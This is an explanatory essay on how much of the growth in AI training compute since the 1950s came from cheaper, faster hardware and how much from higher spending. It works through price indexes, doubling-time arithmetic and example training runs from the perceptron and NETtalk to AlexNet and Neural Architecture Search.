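# Hardware progress and spending as sources of growth in AI training compute, from the 1950s to the next decade

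## What does it mean to split compute growth between hardware and spending?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in an AI model's final training run, the calculation in which the model learns from its data. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Hardware has improved by something like 1.4 or 1.5 times a year for decades, while training compute now grows 5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation has kept falling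 rapidly since then, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

Nearly all of the gap comes from spending, as developers buy or rent more chips and run them for longer. In its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, OpenAI reported that custom chips did more operations per second for a given price, but that compute grew primarily because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Measuring how much each factor contributed takes some definitions and a little arithmetic, and the result depends on a couple of choices that are easy to miss.

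### Operations, speed and price

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. A training run's total FLOP equals the average speed its chips achieve together, in FLOP/s, multiplied by the run's length in seconds.

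Training compute here covers only the run that produces the finished model, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. It excludes experiments and failed attempts, which can use a lot of compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run.

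The familiar yardstick for hardware progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number would double every year for ten years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years (Intel, *Moore's Law*, 2023). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that people often simplify the law to a doubling of computing performance every two years. Performance is a different quantity from transistor count, even if the two moved together for a long time.

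Price-performance, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, is the more useful measure for questions about money. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the same data give 45%.

### Two ways to take compute apart

The first split has two factors:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Splitting compute growth this way counts increases in operations per dollar as hardware progress and attributes all other growth to spending. Compute doubles if a developer's budget doubles and chips stay the same, or if chips give twice as many operations per dollar and the budget stays the same.

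The second split follows the physical machinery:

training compute = speed per chip × number of chips × training time × utilisation

Speed per chip means the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs.

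Two real training runs illustrate the formula. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took five to six days to train on two graphics chips, each with a peak of about 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation and estimated the total at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations directly from the network's design gives a similar figure, 4.7 × 10^17. ImageGPT, a model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI estimates its total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, based on 30% utilisation.

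Compute therefore rose about 16,000-fold between the two. Chip-days rose 227-fold, speed per chip rose 79-fold (partly from a switch to shorter, less precise numbers), and the assumed utilisation fell slightly. Estimates of this kind are rough, and Epoch AI calls one "confident" if it is probably right to within a factor of three. An error that large would make a comparison of two similar models unreliable, but it matters little when explaining a 16,000-fold increase.

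Utilisation contributes little to the growth in training compute. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Epoch AI leaves it out of its breakdown because both the sample and the trend are small.

### Why more chips and longer runs are both spending

The two splits describe the same run, and the chip-hour connects them. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so the number of chip-hours is the number of chips multiplied by the training time. Cottier and colleagues calculate the cost of a run on rented hardware as

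cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Growth in the number of chips and growth in training time both belong on the spending side of the first split, because increasing either one raises the cost in proportion. At the same hourly price per chip, using a thousand chips for a hundred hours costs the same as using a hundred chips for a thousand hours, since both come to 100,000 chip-hours.

This is less obvious for a company that owns its chips, since running them for another month involves no new purchase. But the chips lose value in that month because better ones keep arriving. Cottier and colleagues estimate that this alone reduces a chip's value to about 72% of its purchase price after one year. They charge each training run for the value its chips lose during the run. This amortised cost can be far below the cost of buying the hardware. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, they estimate $40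 million for amortised hardware and energy, compared with $800 million to acquire the cluster.

The first split requires spending to be measured as amortised cost. With purchase cost, a longer run would appear to add compute at no extra cost, so training time would need its own factor. The choice greatly affects the estimated cost of a training run but has little effect on how fast spending grows. Cottier and colleagues find that amortised cost has grown 2.4 times a year and purchase cost 2.5 times.

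### Speed per chip is not speed per dollar

Both splits contain a hardware factor, but one measures speed per chip and the other measures speed per dollar. Suppose a new chip is three times as fast as the old one and costs three times as much. Speed per chip triples, but speed per dollar stays the same. A developer with a fixed budget can buy only a third as many chips, so its total computing speed doesn't change.

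The distinction has no practical effect when chip prices are stable, and Intel's statement of Moore's law includes the condition that costs barely rise. But AI chip prices have risen. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the data-centre chips that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a short format common in AI, grew by 62.3% a year, while launch prices grew by 14.8% a year. Speed per dollar grew by only 40.8% a year, close to the 41.4% obtained by dividing 1.623 by 1.148.

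The gap between performance per chip and performance per dollar grows over time. Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and Epoch AI estimates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar has improved about 37-fold, so using the 200-fold figure to measure how much cheaper computing has become would overstate the improvement by a factor of more than five.

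Hardware's share of the growth will usually look larger in the second split than in the first, even with identical data. When a new chip is faster but more expensive, the second split counts all of the added speed as better hardware, while the first counts the part that buyers paid extra for as spending. Both splits are valid, but the first, which uses speed per dollar, is the relevant one for asking what would happen if budgets stopped growing, because a fixed budget buys fewer chips when their price rises.

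### From yearly growth to doubling times

Some researchers report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. For a quantity that multiplies by g each year,

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of doublings in a year is the same fraction turned upside down.

| Yearly growth | Doublings per year | Doubling time | What has grown, or was to grow, at this rate | Source |
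|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.20 | 5.0 years | Launch prices of Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 1.41 times | 0.50 | 2.0 years | Transistors per chip, in Moore's law as revised in 1975 | Intel |
| 1.49 times | 0.58 | 1.7 years | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| 2 times | 1.00 | 12 months | Transistors per chip, in Moore's forecast of 1965 | Intel |
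| 2.4 times | 1.26 | 9.5 months | Amortised cost of training frontier models since 2016 | Cottier and colleagues |
| 5 times | 2.32 | 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | Epoch AI |

Frontier models are the few with the most training compute at the time of their release.

Economists often state hardware progress as a falling price. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) cites studies in which the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 25 to 45% a year. After a 25% fall, a dollar buys 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as much computing power, and after a 45% fall it buys 1.82 times as much. Annual growth factors of 1.4 and 1.5 both fall within this range.

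### Why the shares use logarithms

Suppose, hypothetically, that training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and price-performance by a factor of 1.41. Spending must then grow by a factor of 2.83, since 1.41 × 2.83 is about 4. How much of the growth in compute came from hardware?

The percentage increases in hardware and spending don't add up to the increase in compute. Compute rose by 300%, but hardware rose by 41% and spending by 183%, a total of 224%. The missing 76 points belong to both factors at once, because the extra money also bought the better chips. If the factors are instead applied one after the other, hardware's share depends on which comes first, and there is no factual reason to prefer either order. If hardware improves first, it takes compute from 1 to 1.41, which is 14% of the total rise. If spending grows first, hardware then takes compute from 2.83 to 4, which is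 39% of the rise.

Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. In practice this means counting doublings. Compute that grows 4 times a year doubles twice a year. Price-performance that grows 1.41 times a year makes half a doubling, and spending makes the other one and a half. Half a doubling out of two is a quarter, so hardware supplied 25% of the growth and spending 75%. As a formula,

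hardware's share = ln(yearly growth of hardware) / ln(yearly growth of compute)

Epoch AI uses the same method to split growth among three factors: speed per chip, number of chips and training time. It divides the logarithm of each factor's yearly growth by the sum of the three logarithms. You can also calculate a factor's share by dividing the doubling time of compute by the doubling time of that factor. In the invented case, compute doubles every 6 months and price-performance every 24, so the share of price-performance is 6/24, again a quarter.

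Logarithms also give the same split over any period when growth rates are constant. Over two years in the same example, compute grows 16-fold and hardware doubles. By simple percentages, hardware's share would fall from 14% over one year to 7% over two. In logarithms, hardware accounts for one of compute's four doublings, which is still a quarter.

The split is an accounting exercise and doesn't establish cause and effect. If hardware's share is 25%, it doesn't follow that compute would have grown three-quarters as fast, measured in doublings, without better chips. Cheaper computing may lead developers to spend more, in which case spending would also have grown more slowly without hardware progress. Developers might instead have spent more to make up for stagnant chips, and the split can't show which would have happened.

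### A smaller share of faster growth

Hardware's share of compute growth can fall even if hardware progress doesn't slow, because the share also depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose that budgets are flat at first and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.41 a year. Compute then grows at the same rate, and hardware accounts for all of the growth. If spending then starts to grow by a factor of 2.83 a year, hardware's share drops to a quarter. But chips are improving as fast as before, and over ten years they still multiply compute by 32.

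Something similar happened in AI. Sevilla and colleagues find that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace of hardware progress, and every five to six months afterwards, excluding a separate group of very large models. Hardware's share of growth shrank mainly because budgets, chip counts and training times began growing much faster. If spending stopped growing, hardware's share would return to 100% even if chips improved no faster than before, and total growth would be much slower.

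## Did hardware alone drive growth before 2010?

The price of computing fell fast enough between the 1950s and 2010 to account for all of the growth in training compute. In the most detailed price series, it fell faster than training compute grew, so the cost of a typical training run must have declined. Neither result follows from the usual evidence that hardware alone drove growth, which is that hardware improved about as fast as training compute grew. Budgets could still have risen or fallen manyfold, and surviving details of what AI researchers used suggest that spending per run both rose and fell over the period.

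### The measured trend

In 2019 OpenAI extended its analysis to older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. It found that training compute doubled about every two years from then until 2012. Where possible, the researchers programmed the old models again and counted the operations. Many of the original papers left out details of the computer, and computer designs varied a lot, so the researchers aimed for estimates within a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two to three for models after 2012.

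Sevilla and colleagues estimated the growth in training compute from 19 systems dating from 1952 to 2010. To enter their dataset, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results and improve on earlier work. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. They dropped the few systems that used far less compute than others of the same time, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Along this line, compute rises from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP to 2 × 10^14 FLOP, doubling every 21.3 months, or growing by a factor of 1.48 a year.

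The error margin comes from repeating the fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two. The resulting 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 17.0 to 29.3 months, equivalent to growth of 1.63 to 1.33 times a year. The paper rounds its result to 20 months in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion. The 18-month figure is generous, since it implies growth of 1.59 times a year.

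| Fit | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.48 times |
| Same, extended to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 | 1.53 times |
| Same, record-setting systems only | 10 | 19.9 months | 14.4 to 30.4 | 1.52 times |
| OpenAI, 1959 to 2012 | about 10 | about 24 months | none given | 1.41 times |

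Extending the period to 2011 adds seven systems, more than a quarter of the enlarged sample, from years when growth was already picking up. Record-setting systems are those that used more compute than any earlier system. Sevilla and colleagues advise against relying on them because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the fit. Still, training compute grew at about the same rate for record-setting systems as for ordinary milestones.

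The random factor of two in the resampling is much smaller than the factor of ten that OpenAI allowed for old systems. The larger error would have little effect on the slope, because the line covers nearly ten orders of magnitude. The doubling time would be about 24 months if the line's 1952 end were ten times higher, and about 19 months if it were ten times lower.

A bigger problem is that the sample has only nineteen systems over 58 years, or about three a decade. That is enough to estimate an average growth rate but not to tell whether growth was steady. Sevilla and colleagues also suspect that a larger sample would give a slightly longer doubling time, because obscure, low-budget papers are easier to find from recent years than from the 1960s.

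### What equal growth rates leave open

Solved for spending, the split between spending and operations per dollar gives

yearly growth of spending per run = yearly growth of compute / yearly growth of operations per dollar

Spending per training run therefore fell if the number of operations a dollar bought grew by more than a factor of 1.48 each year, and rose if it grew by less.

Nordhaus collected price and performance data for about 250 computing devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated the cost of a standard computation on each, including both buying and running the machine. After inflation, this cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980. A dollar therefore bought 1.45 (e^0.37) times as much computing each year in the first period and 1.90 (e^0.64) times as much in the second.

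The data up to 1980 are consistent with flat budgets, but also with large changes in spending. Operations per dollar grew 1.45 times a year and training compute grew 1.48 times a year, which implies that spending per run rose by about 2% a year. At the lower end of the wide interval around 1.48, spending per run would have fallen by 8% a year, or 20-fold over 35 years. At the upper end, it would have risen by 13% a year, or 65-fold over the same period.

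The answer is clearer after 1980, when operations per dollar grew by a factor of 1.90 a year. That is above the whole interval for growth in training compute, so if compute stayed on its trend, spending per run must have fallen, with a central estimate of 22% a year.

Nordhaus also estimated the rate for each decade. The last column below assumes that training compute grew by a factor of 1.48 each year throughout, but the 19 systems are too few to confirm this.

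| Period | Yearly growth of operations per dollar | Implied yearly change in spending per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.57 times | −6% |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53 times | −3% |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44 times | +3% |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24 times | +19% |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10 times | −30% |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84 times | −20% |

At these rates, operations per dollar increased about 110,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. Training compute on the fitted trend rose about 120,000-fold over the same period, so spending per run ended roughly where it began. Almost all of the fall in spending per run came after 1990, when it dropped by a factor of about 60.

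The reliability of this conclusion depends on the price series. Nordhaus chained together several measures of performance, from the time a machine took to add two numbers to modern test programs, so errors at each link could have accumulated over the decades. To check, he had a personal computer timed on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The test showed it was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person working by hand. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10^11, which is close enough that accumulated error is not a major concern.

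Other price indexes differ from Nordhaus's by much more. The US government's index for computers fell by only about 19 to 23% a year between 1969 and 2004, again in logarithmic terms, while Nordhaus's fell by 51% a year over nearly the same period. If the official index is right, operations per dollar grew by a factor of 1.21 to 1.26 a year, and spending per run must have risen by 17 to 23% a year. Two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found price declines of 37 and 38% a year, which would make spending per run almost flat.

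Nordhaus's series is the better guide here because it prices computation, which is what a training run uses. By his account, the government indexes value a computer by its components and features and do not measure performance directly. Computers also came to include much that does no computing. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor, and the rest of the money went on disk drives, software, the case and other items. Whether spending rose or fell depends on the choice of index, so the conclusion that it fell is only as strong as the case for pricing computations directly.

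### The computers AI researchers had

Price series show how much computing a dollar could buy, but not how much AI researchers bought. The best-known account of their purchases is Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used many of the machines himself. His general price figures show the computing available at a given cost rising a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or by a factor of 1.41 a year. They are close to the figures of Nordhaus, who borrowed one of Moravec's performance formulas.

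In his account of AI research, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second).

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704. In the 1960s they had medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars and ran at a good fraction of a MIPS. Support fell sharply after 1970, and for most of that decade researchers used PDP-10 computers, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. The manufacturer gave Stanford's AI laboratory a slightly faster one. In the early 1980s many groups bought VAX computers, which cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. By the mid-1980s a Sun-3 workstation offered about the same speed for $10,000, and by 1990 a basic personal computer did so for $1,000.

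Researchers used the gains from better hardware to get cheaper machines and more of them. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, attributes this to shrinking funds shared among a growing number of computers.

If the speed of the machines barely changed, faster machines can't explain why training compute rose about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. The growth must have come from some combination of more machines, programs that used more of their speed, and longer training runs. Longer runs are the most likely explanation, because a researcher could leave a workstation running over the weekend, whereas a laboratory could hardly give one experiment a shared, multimillion-dollar computer for a week.

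In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's argument by asking whether it concerned the median researcher's computer or the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. If it was the latter, Moravec had to show what that maximum was between 1960 and 1990. The question matters even more for training compute, because the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues consists of notable systems, which may have used unusual machines.

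Moravec replied to Hanson that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer, and that the few that existed went mostly to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Computer chess was the main visible exception, because manufacturers lent their best machines for the publicity. He also mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks at a time over holidays, and said that many others had done the same. Two dozen idle workstations running for two weeks supply about 8,000 machine-hours without any new purchases. So experiments could grow even while each machine stayed at 1 MIPS, and some of the growth in compute would not have appeared in budgets.

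### NETtalk on a VAX

The machine and running time are both documented for at least one milestone of the 1980s, NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce written English. It read text through a seven-letter window and chose the speech sound for the middle letter. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained it on 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech, and it got 95% of the sounds right after 50 passes. The network had 18,629 adjustable weights. On a VAX 11/780, a version with 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second. Sejnowski and Rosenberg say they kept their networks small because computing resources were limited, and that a network with a seven-letter window took a few days to train.

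These details are enough for a rough estimate of compute. If words average five letters, 50 passes come to 256,000 letters. Each letter takes about six operations per weight, two for the forward calculation and four for the corrections that follow it, which gives a total of 2.9 × 10^10 operations. At about 1.1 letters a second, the full network would have needed 66 hours, which fits "a few days". The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues is at about 2.6 × 10^10 in 1987, so NETtalk used a typical amount of compute for a milestone system of its time.

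The cost of the run depends on how much of the VAX's price is charged to it. Nordhaus's method charges 10% of a machine's price a year for interest and another 10% for depreciation, and spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use. A $100,000 VAX then costs $10 an hour, and the NETtalk run about $660, excluding electricity and staff. By 1987, there were much cheaper ways to do the run. In a table of 1988 speeds in doc.surf's *NETtalk artificial neural network*, a Sun workstation with an added arithmetic unit trains the network slightly faster than the VAX. At Moravec's workstation price of $10,000, the run would have cost about $66.

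For comparison, the perceptron was publicly demonstrated in 1958 on the US Weather Bureau's IBM 704. The machine cost $2,000,000, according to Visionary Marketing (2024), which retells the *New York Times* report of that July. By the same method, an hour on it cost $200. How long the demonstration ran is unclear, but the trend line for 1958 is at about 3 × 10^5 operations. Moravec's chart of AI computers begins at about 0.1 MIPS, a tenth of the VAX's speed. If the 704 also did useful arithmetic at a tenth of the VAX's rate for NETtalk, a run of that size would have taken less than half a minute and cost about $1.40, or about $6 in 1987 dollars.

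Between a typical run of 1958 and NETtalk, compute rose about 90,000-fold. The machine was 10 times as fast and ran for 9,000 times as long. After inflation, an hour on the machine became about 80 times cheaper if NETtalk used a VAX, and 800 times cheaper if it used a workstation. Because the machine was also faster, operations per dollar rose by a factor of 800 to 8,000. The rest of the growth, a factor of about 10 to 100, came from higher spending per run. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplied about 60 to 80% of the growth and spending the rest.

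This comparison rests on one pair of runs and on an assumed speed for the 704 that could be several times too high or too low. It also shows less hardware progress than Nordhaus's decade rates, which compound to about 28,000-fold over the same years. AI laboratories' hardware may have improved more slowly than the market's because they kept old machines, as Moravec describes for the 1970s. Even so, the example shows how spending could rise unnoticed while compute seemed to track hardware. The increase from $6 to a few hundred dollars was too small to need a funding agency's decision.

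From 1958 to 1987, the machines that researchers used became only moderately faster but far cheaper, so speed per dollar grew more than speed per machine. The opposite is true of recent AI chips, which have become faster and more expensive. Measured by speed per machine, hardware accounts for only 20% of the growth in this example.

### Limits on use and on willingness to pay

OpenAI did not attribute the early trend to hardware alone. It thought the trend was probably due both to limits on how much compute could be used for those results and to how much people were willing to spend on scaling up experiments, though it said the data could not support a strong conclusion. Other evidence suggests that both factors limited growth.

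Powerful parallel computers existed in the 1980s, and some suited neural networks. The article on doc.surf reports a 52-fold speedup for NETtalk on a Connection Machine with 16,384 small processors, and a 340-fold speedup on a ten-processor computer called Warp. In the time an ordinary machine took for one training run, Warp could have finished a run hundreds of times larger. Training compute could have been far above its trend by 1988 if researchers had used such machines routinely.

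Most did not, partly because the machines were hard to use for anything that did not fit their design. Moravec told Hanson that he spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to adapt a robot-mapping program to a later Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop workstation ran at 20. He said similar machines in other AI laboratories got very little use.

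Large machines also gave poor value. Nordhaus calculates that IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Two years of hardware progress explain some of that gap, but most of it is due to the supercomputer's size. This weakens the division between spending and hardware, which assumes that operations per dollar depend only on the year. For a researcher before 2010, they also depended on the size of the run, because further operations cost much more once a run outgrew one cheap machine.

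Some leading researchers also saw little reason to want more compute. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were good enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec said this attitude was a minor reason for the lack of computing power and the major reason was a shortage of money.

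After 1990, though, spending explains less of the growth. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a slide from Moravec's work, the price of an AI researcher's computer stopped falling in 1990, at a few thousand dollars, and its speed then doubled every year to reach 1,000 MIPS in 2000, a thousandfold gain. Training compute on the fitted trend rose about 50-fold over the same decade. If programs used the same fraction of a machine's rated speed as NETtalk did, a run on the trend line would have taken about eight days on a typical machine in 1990 and about ten hours in 2000. Researchers could therefore have trained much larger models on computers they already had by letting runs take as long as before.

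That suggests there were limits on what they could usefully do with the compute. It may also reflect which ambitious projects found support. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself to play backgammon well enough to beat experts. Tech Monitor reported that it ran on a single RS/6000 workstation. A few years later, IBM was willing to pay for a large machine to play chess. That machine, Deep Blue, had 256 special-purpose chips and relied on search and hand-tuned rules.

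### Why funding cuts left so little trace

If willingness to spend was one of the limits on training compute, the booms and busts in AI funding should show up in the trend. OpenAI concluded that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had only a small effect on the compute researchers used for training.

The test is weak. Suppose an AI winter had stopped growth completely for five years. With a doubling time of two years, training compute would have ended up 5.7 times below its trend, which is less than the factor-of-ten error that OpenAI allowed for in a single old estimate. The data cover about ten systems over more than half a century, so a freeze of that length could easily go unnoticed. A winter may also reduce the number of projects without making the largest ones smaller, and an analysis of notable systems would miss that too.

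Moravec's account suggests another reason. Funding fell, but the price of a 1-MIPS computer fell faster, so laboratories could keep the same computing power and even spread it over more machines. If this is right, the smooth trend doesn't show that budgets were steady, because hardware progress may have hidden their ups and downs.

### How far "hardware alone" holds

The claim holds up fairly well as a description of the size of hardware's contribution. Based on Nordhaus's prices, hardware accounts for about 95% of the growth in training compute up to 1980 and about 165% afterwards. A share above 100% means that hardware improved faster than compute grew, while spending per run fell. The official price index gives a much lower share, 48 to 59%, but it measures the cost of arithmetic poorly. The comparison between 1958 and NETtalk gives 60 to 80%. Hardware was very likely the largest source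 of growth in every part of the period, and its share for the whole period is probably close to or above 100%.

The claim that hardware alone drove growth is harder to defend, because it suggests that researchers spent the same amount each year and got more compute as machines improved. For most of the period, they got machines of roughly the same speed at a lower price, and training compute grew because they could afford to run them for longer. Machines became much faster after 1990, but training compute grew far more slowly than machine speed.

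Training compute also did not have to grow at the same rate as hardware. A group that had a computer worth a few million dollars in 1960, and kept spending that much, could have bought a few thousand personal computers in 1990, each as fast as the original machine. It would have struggled to get them to work together on one training run, and hardly anyone in AI was trying. But that much computing power was on sale, at a price AI laboratories had once paid, twenty years before training compute began to grow faster than hardware.

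## What made growth speed up between 2010 and 2018?

Around 2010, the doubling time of training compute fell from about 21 months to less than six. Researchers got one large gain from better hardware by moving neural networks from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. Most of the rest came from using more chips for longer, which required people willing to pay for the computing and new ways to divide the work among chips. In OpenAI's figures, the increase in the number of chips accounts for about 70% of the growth between AlexNet in 2012 and one of the largest training runs of 2016.

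It is unclear exactly when growth sped up. Accounts of deep learning often begin with AlexNet, which won an image-recognition competition in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because by then several groups were training large models on graphics chips, networks as deep as AlexNet already existed, and speech researchers were starting to adopt the approach. The choice hardly affects the doubling time of training compute, which is 5.6 months counted from 2010 and 5.7 months counted from 2012. The slope of the data becomes steeper, without a jump at either date.

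### A single large gain from graphics chips

Manufacturers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic for many pixels. The same design suits neural network training, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU uses most of its transistors for arithmetic, while a general-purpose processor (CPU) uses many of them for control and for keeping data nearby.

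*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a GPU with a CPU by training simple two-layer networks on unlabelled photographs. The GPU was an Nvidia GeForce GTX 280 with 240 small cores, and the CPU had two cores and ran highly optimised software. The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast, and the gain was greatest for the largest networks. For a network with 45 million adjustable weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day.

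Other kinds of model gained less. Networks in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image sped up only about 10-fold, because they need many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. For sparse coding, which represents each image as a combination of a few building blocks, a redesigned algorithm ran 5 to 15 times as fast as earlier methods.

Researchers had to rewrite their software to get these speedups from a GPU. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the job took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic. The rest was spent moving data between the computer's main memory and the GPU. Grouping the transfers for 25 multiplications raised arithmetic's share to as much as 25%. They therefore kept the network's weights on the GPU throughout training and sent over the examples in large blocks. Sevilla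 and colleagues list machine learning experiments on GPUs from as early as 2005, and the need to rewrite software in this way may be why growth didn't speed up until later.

The switch to GPUs could have supplied roughly 30 to 50% of the extra growth in training compute from the start of 2010 to the start of 2018. Over that period, compute doubled about 17 times if it followed the 5.6-month trend, compared with 4.5 times at the pre-2010 pace, a difference of 12.6 doublings. A 12-fold speedup is 3.6 doublings and a 72-fold speedup is 6.2, which would have taken about 6 and 11 years at the old pace. The 30 to 50% estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone was still using CPUs in 2010 and that Raina and colleagues' speedups for fully connected networks also applied to later networks.

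Nearly all of this gain counts as hardware progress rather than spending, because ordinary desktop computers already came with graphics cards of this type. But a laboratory could switch to GPUs only once, and after that its chips improved at the same pace as GPUs in general.

Another way to get more compute was to spread training across a cluster of ordinary machines, which *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls "scaling out", as opposed to "scaling up" with GPUs. At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) scaled out in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. They trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Epoch AI's current table of models has an entry that appears to be this system, at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP. A few months later, a university group published AlexNet, which it had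 trained on two graphics cards in less than a week. The table lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly the same total.

### From a few chips to hundreds

Once researchers had moved to GPUs, the obvious next step was to use more of them, though this was harder than it sounds. The usual method, data parallelism, gives each chip a copy of the network and a different share of the training examples. Each chip calculates how the weights should change, and the system combines the results into one update.

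Splitting training across many chips is difficult because training is a long series of small corrections, each of which depends on the one before. Raina and colleagues gave this as the reason such schemes suited their models badly. Adding chips lets the system process more examples per correction, but a correction based on ten times as many examples is less than ten times as useful.

OpenAI divides the period into stages by what most limited training compute. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, more did, but the infrastructure for training on many GPUs at once was uncommon, so most results used one to eight. From 2014 to 2016, that infrastructure became more common and large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs. The main limit was then the diminishing returns of data parallelism.

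In 2016 and 2017 several advances loosened that limit too, at least for some applications. Researchers found ways to train with very large batches of examples. Faster connections between chips reduced the time they spent idle, and Google built specialised AI chips called TPUs. Two other techniques involved work that can easily be split across many machines. In architecture search, a program tries thousands of network designs, and each trial can run separately. In expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, a program plays games using its current network plus a search through possible moves, then trains the network on the results. Thousands of machines can play at once without exchanging data until the games end.

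The worked examples that OpenAI published with its analysis show the change run by run. The last column is its estimate from chip time.

| Run | Published | GPUs | Peak speed of each, in trillions of operations per second | Days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| VGG (images) | 2014 | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 1 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2015 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 2 × 10^19 FLOP |
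| Xception (images) | 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

### Splitting the growth since AlexNet

Between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, a Google project, the number of chips rose 400-fold, the speed of each chip 2.7-fold and the training time 5.1-fold. OpenAI assumed the same utilisation for both, so multiplying these three factors gives the whole increase in training compute, about 5,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for 70% of the growth, chip speed for 11% and training time for 19%.

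Both runs used GPUs, so hardware's contribution here excludes the one-time gain from switching from CPUs. Chip speed grew by a factor of only about 1.27 a year between the two runs, slower than hardware's usual pace, because Google used an older and slower GPU than others were using by 2016. Hardware's share of the growth would be even smaller if measured by speed per dollar, because Google's GPU came from Nvidia's more expensive professional range, while AlexNet ran on gaming cards.

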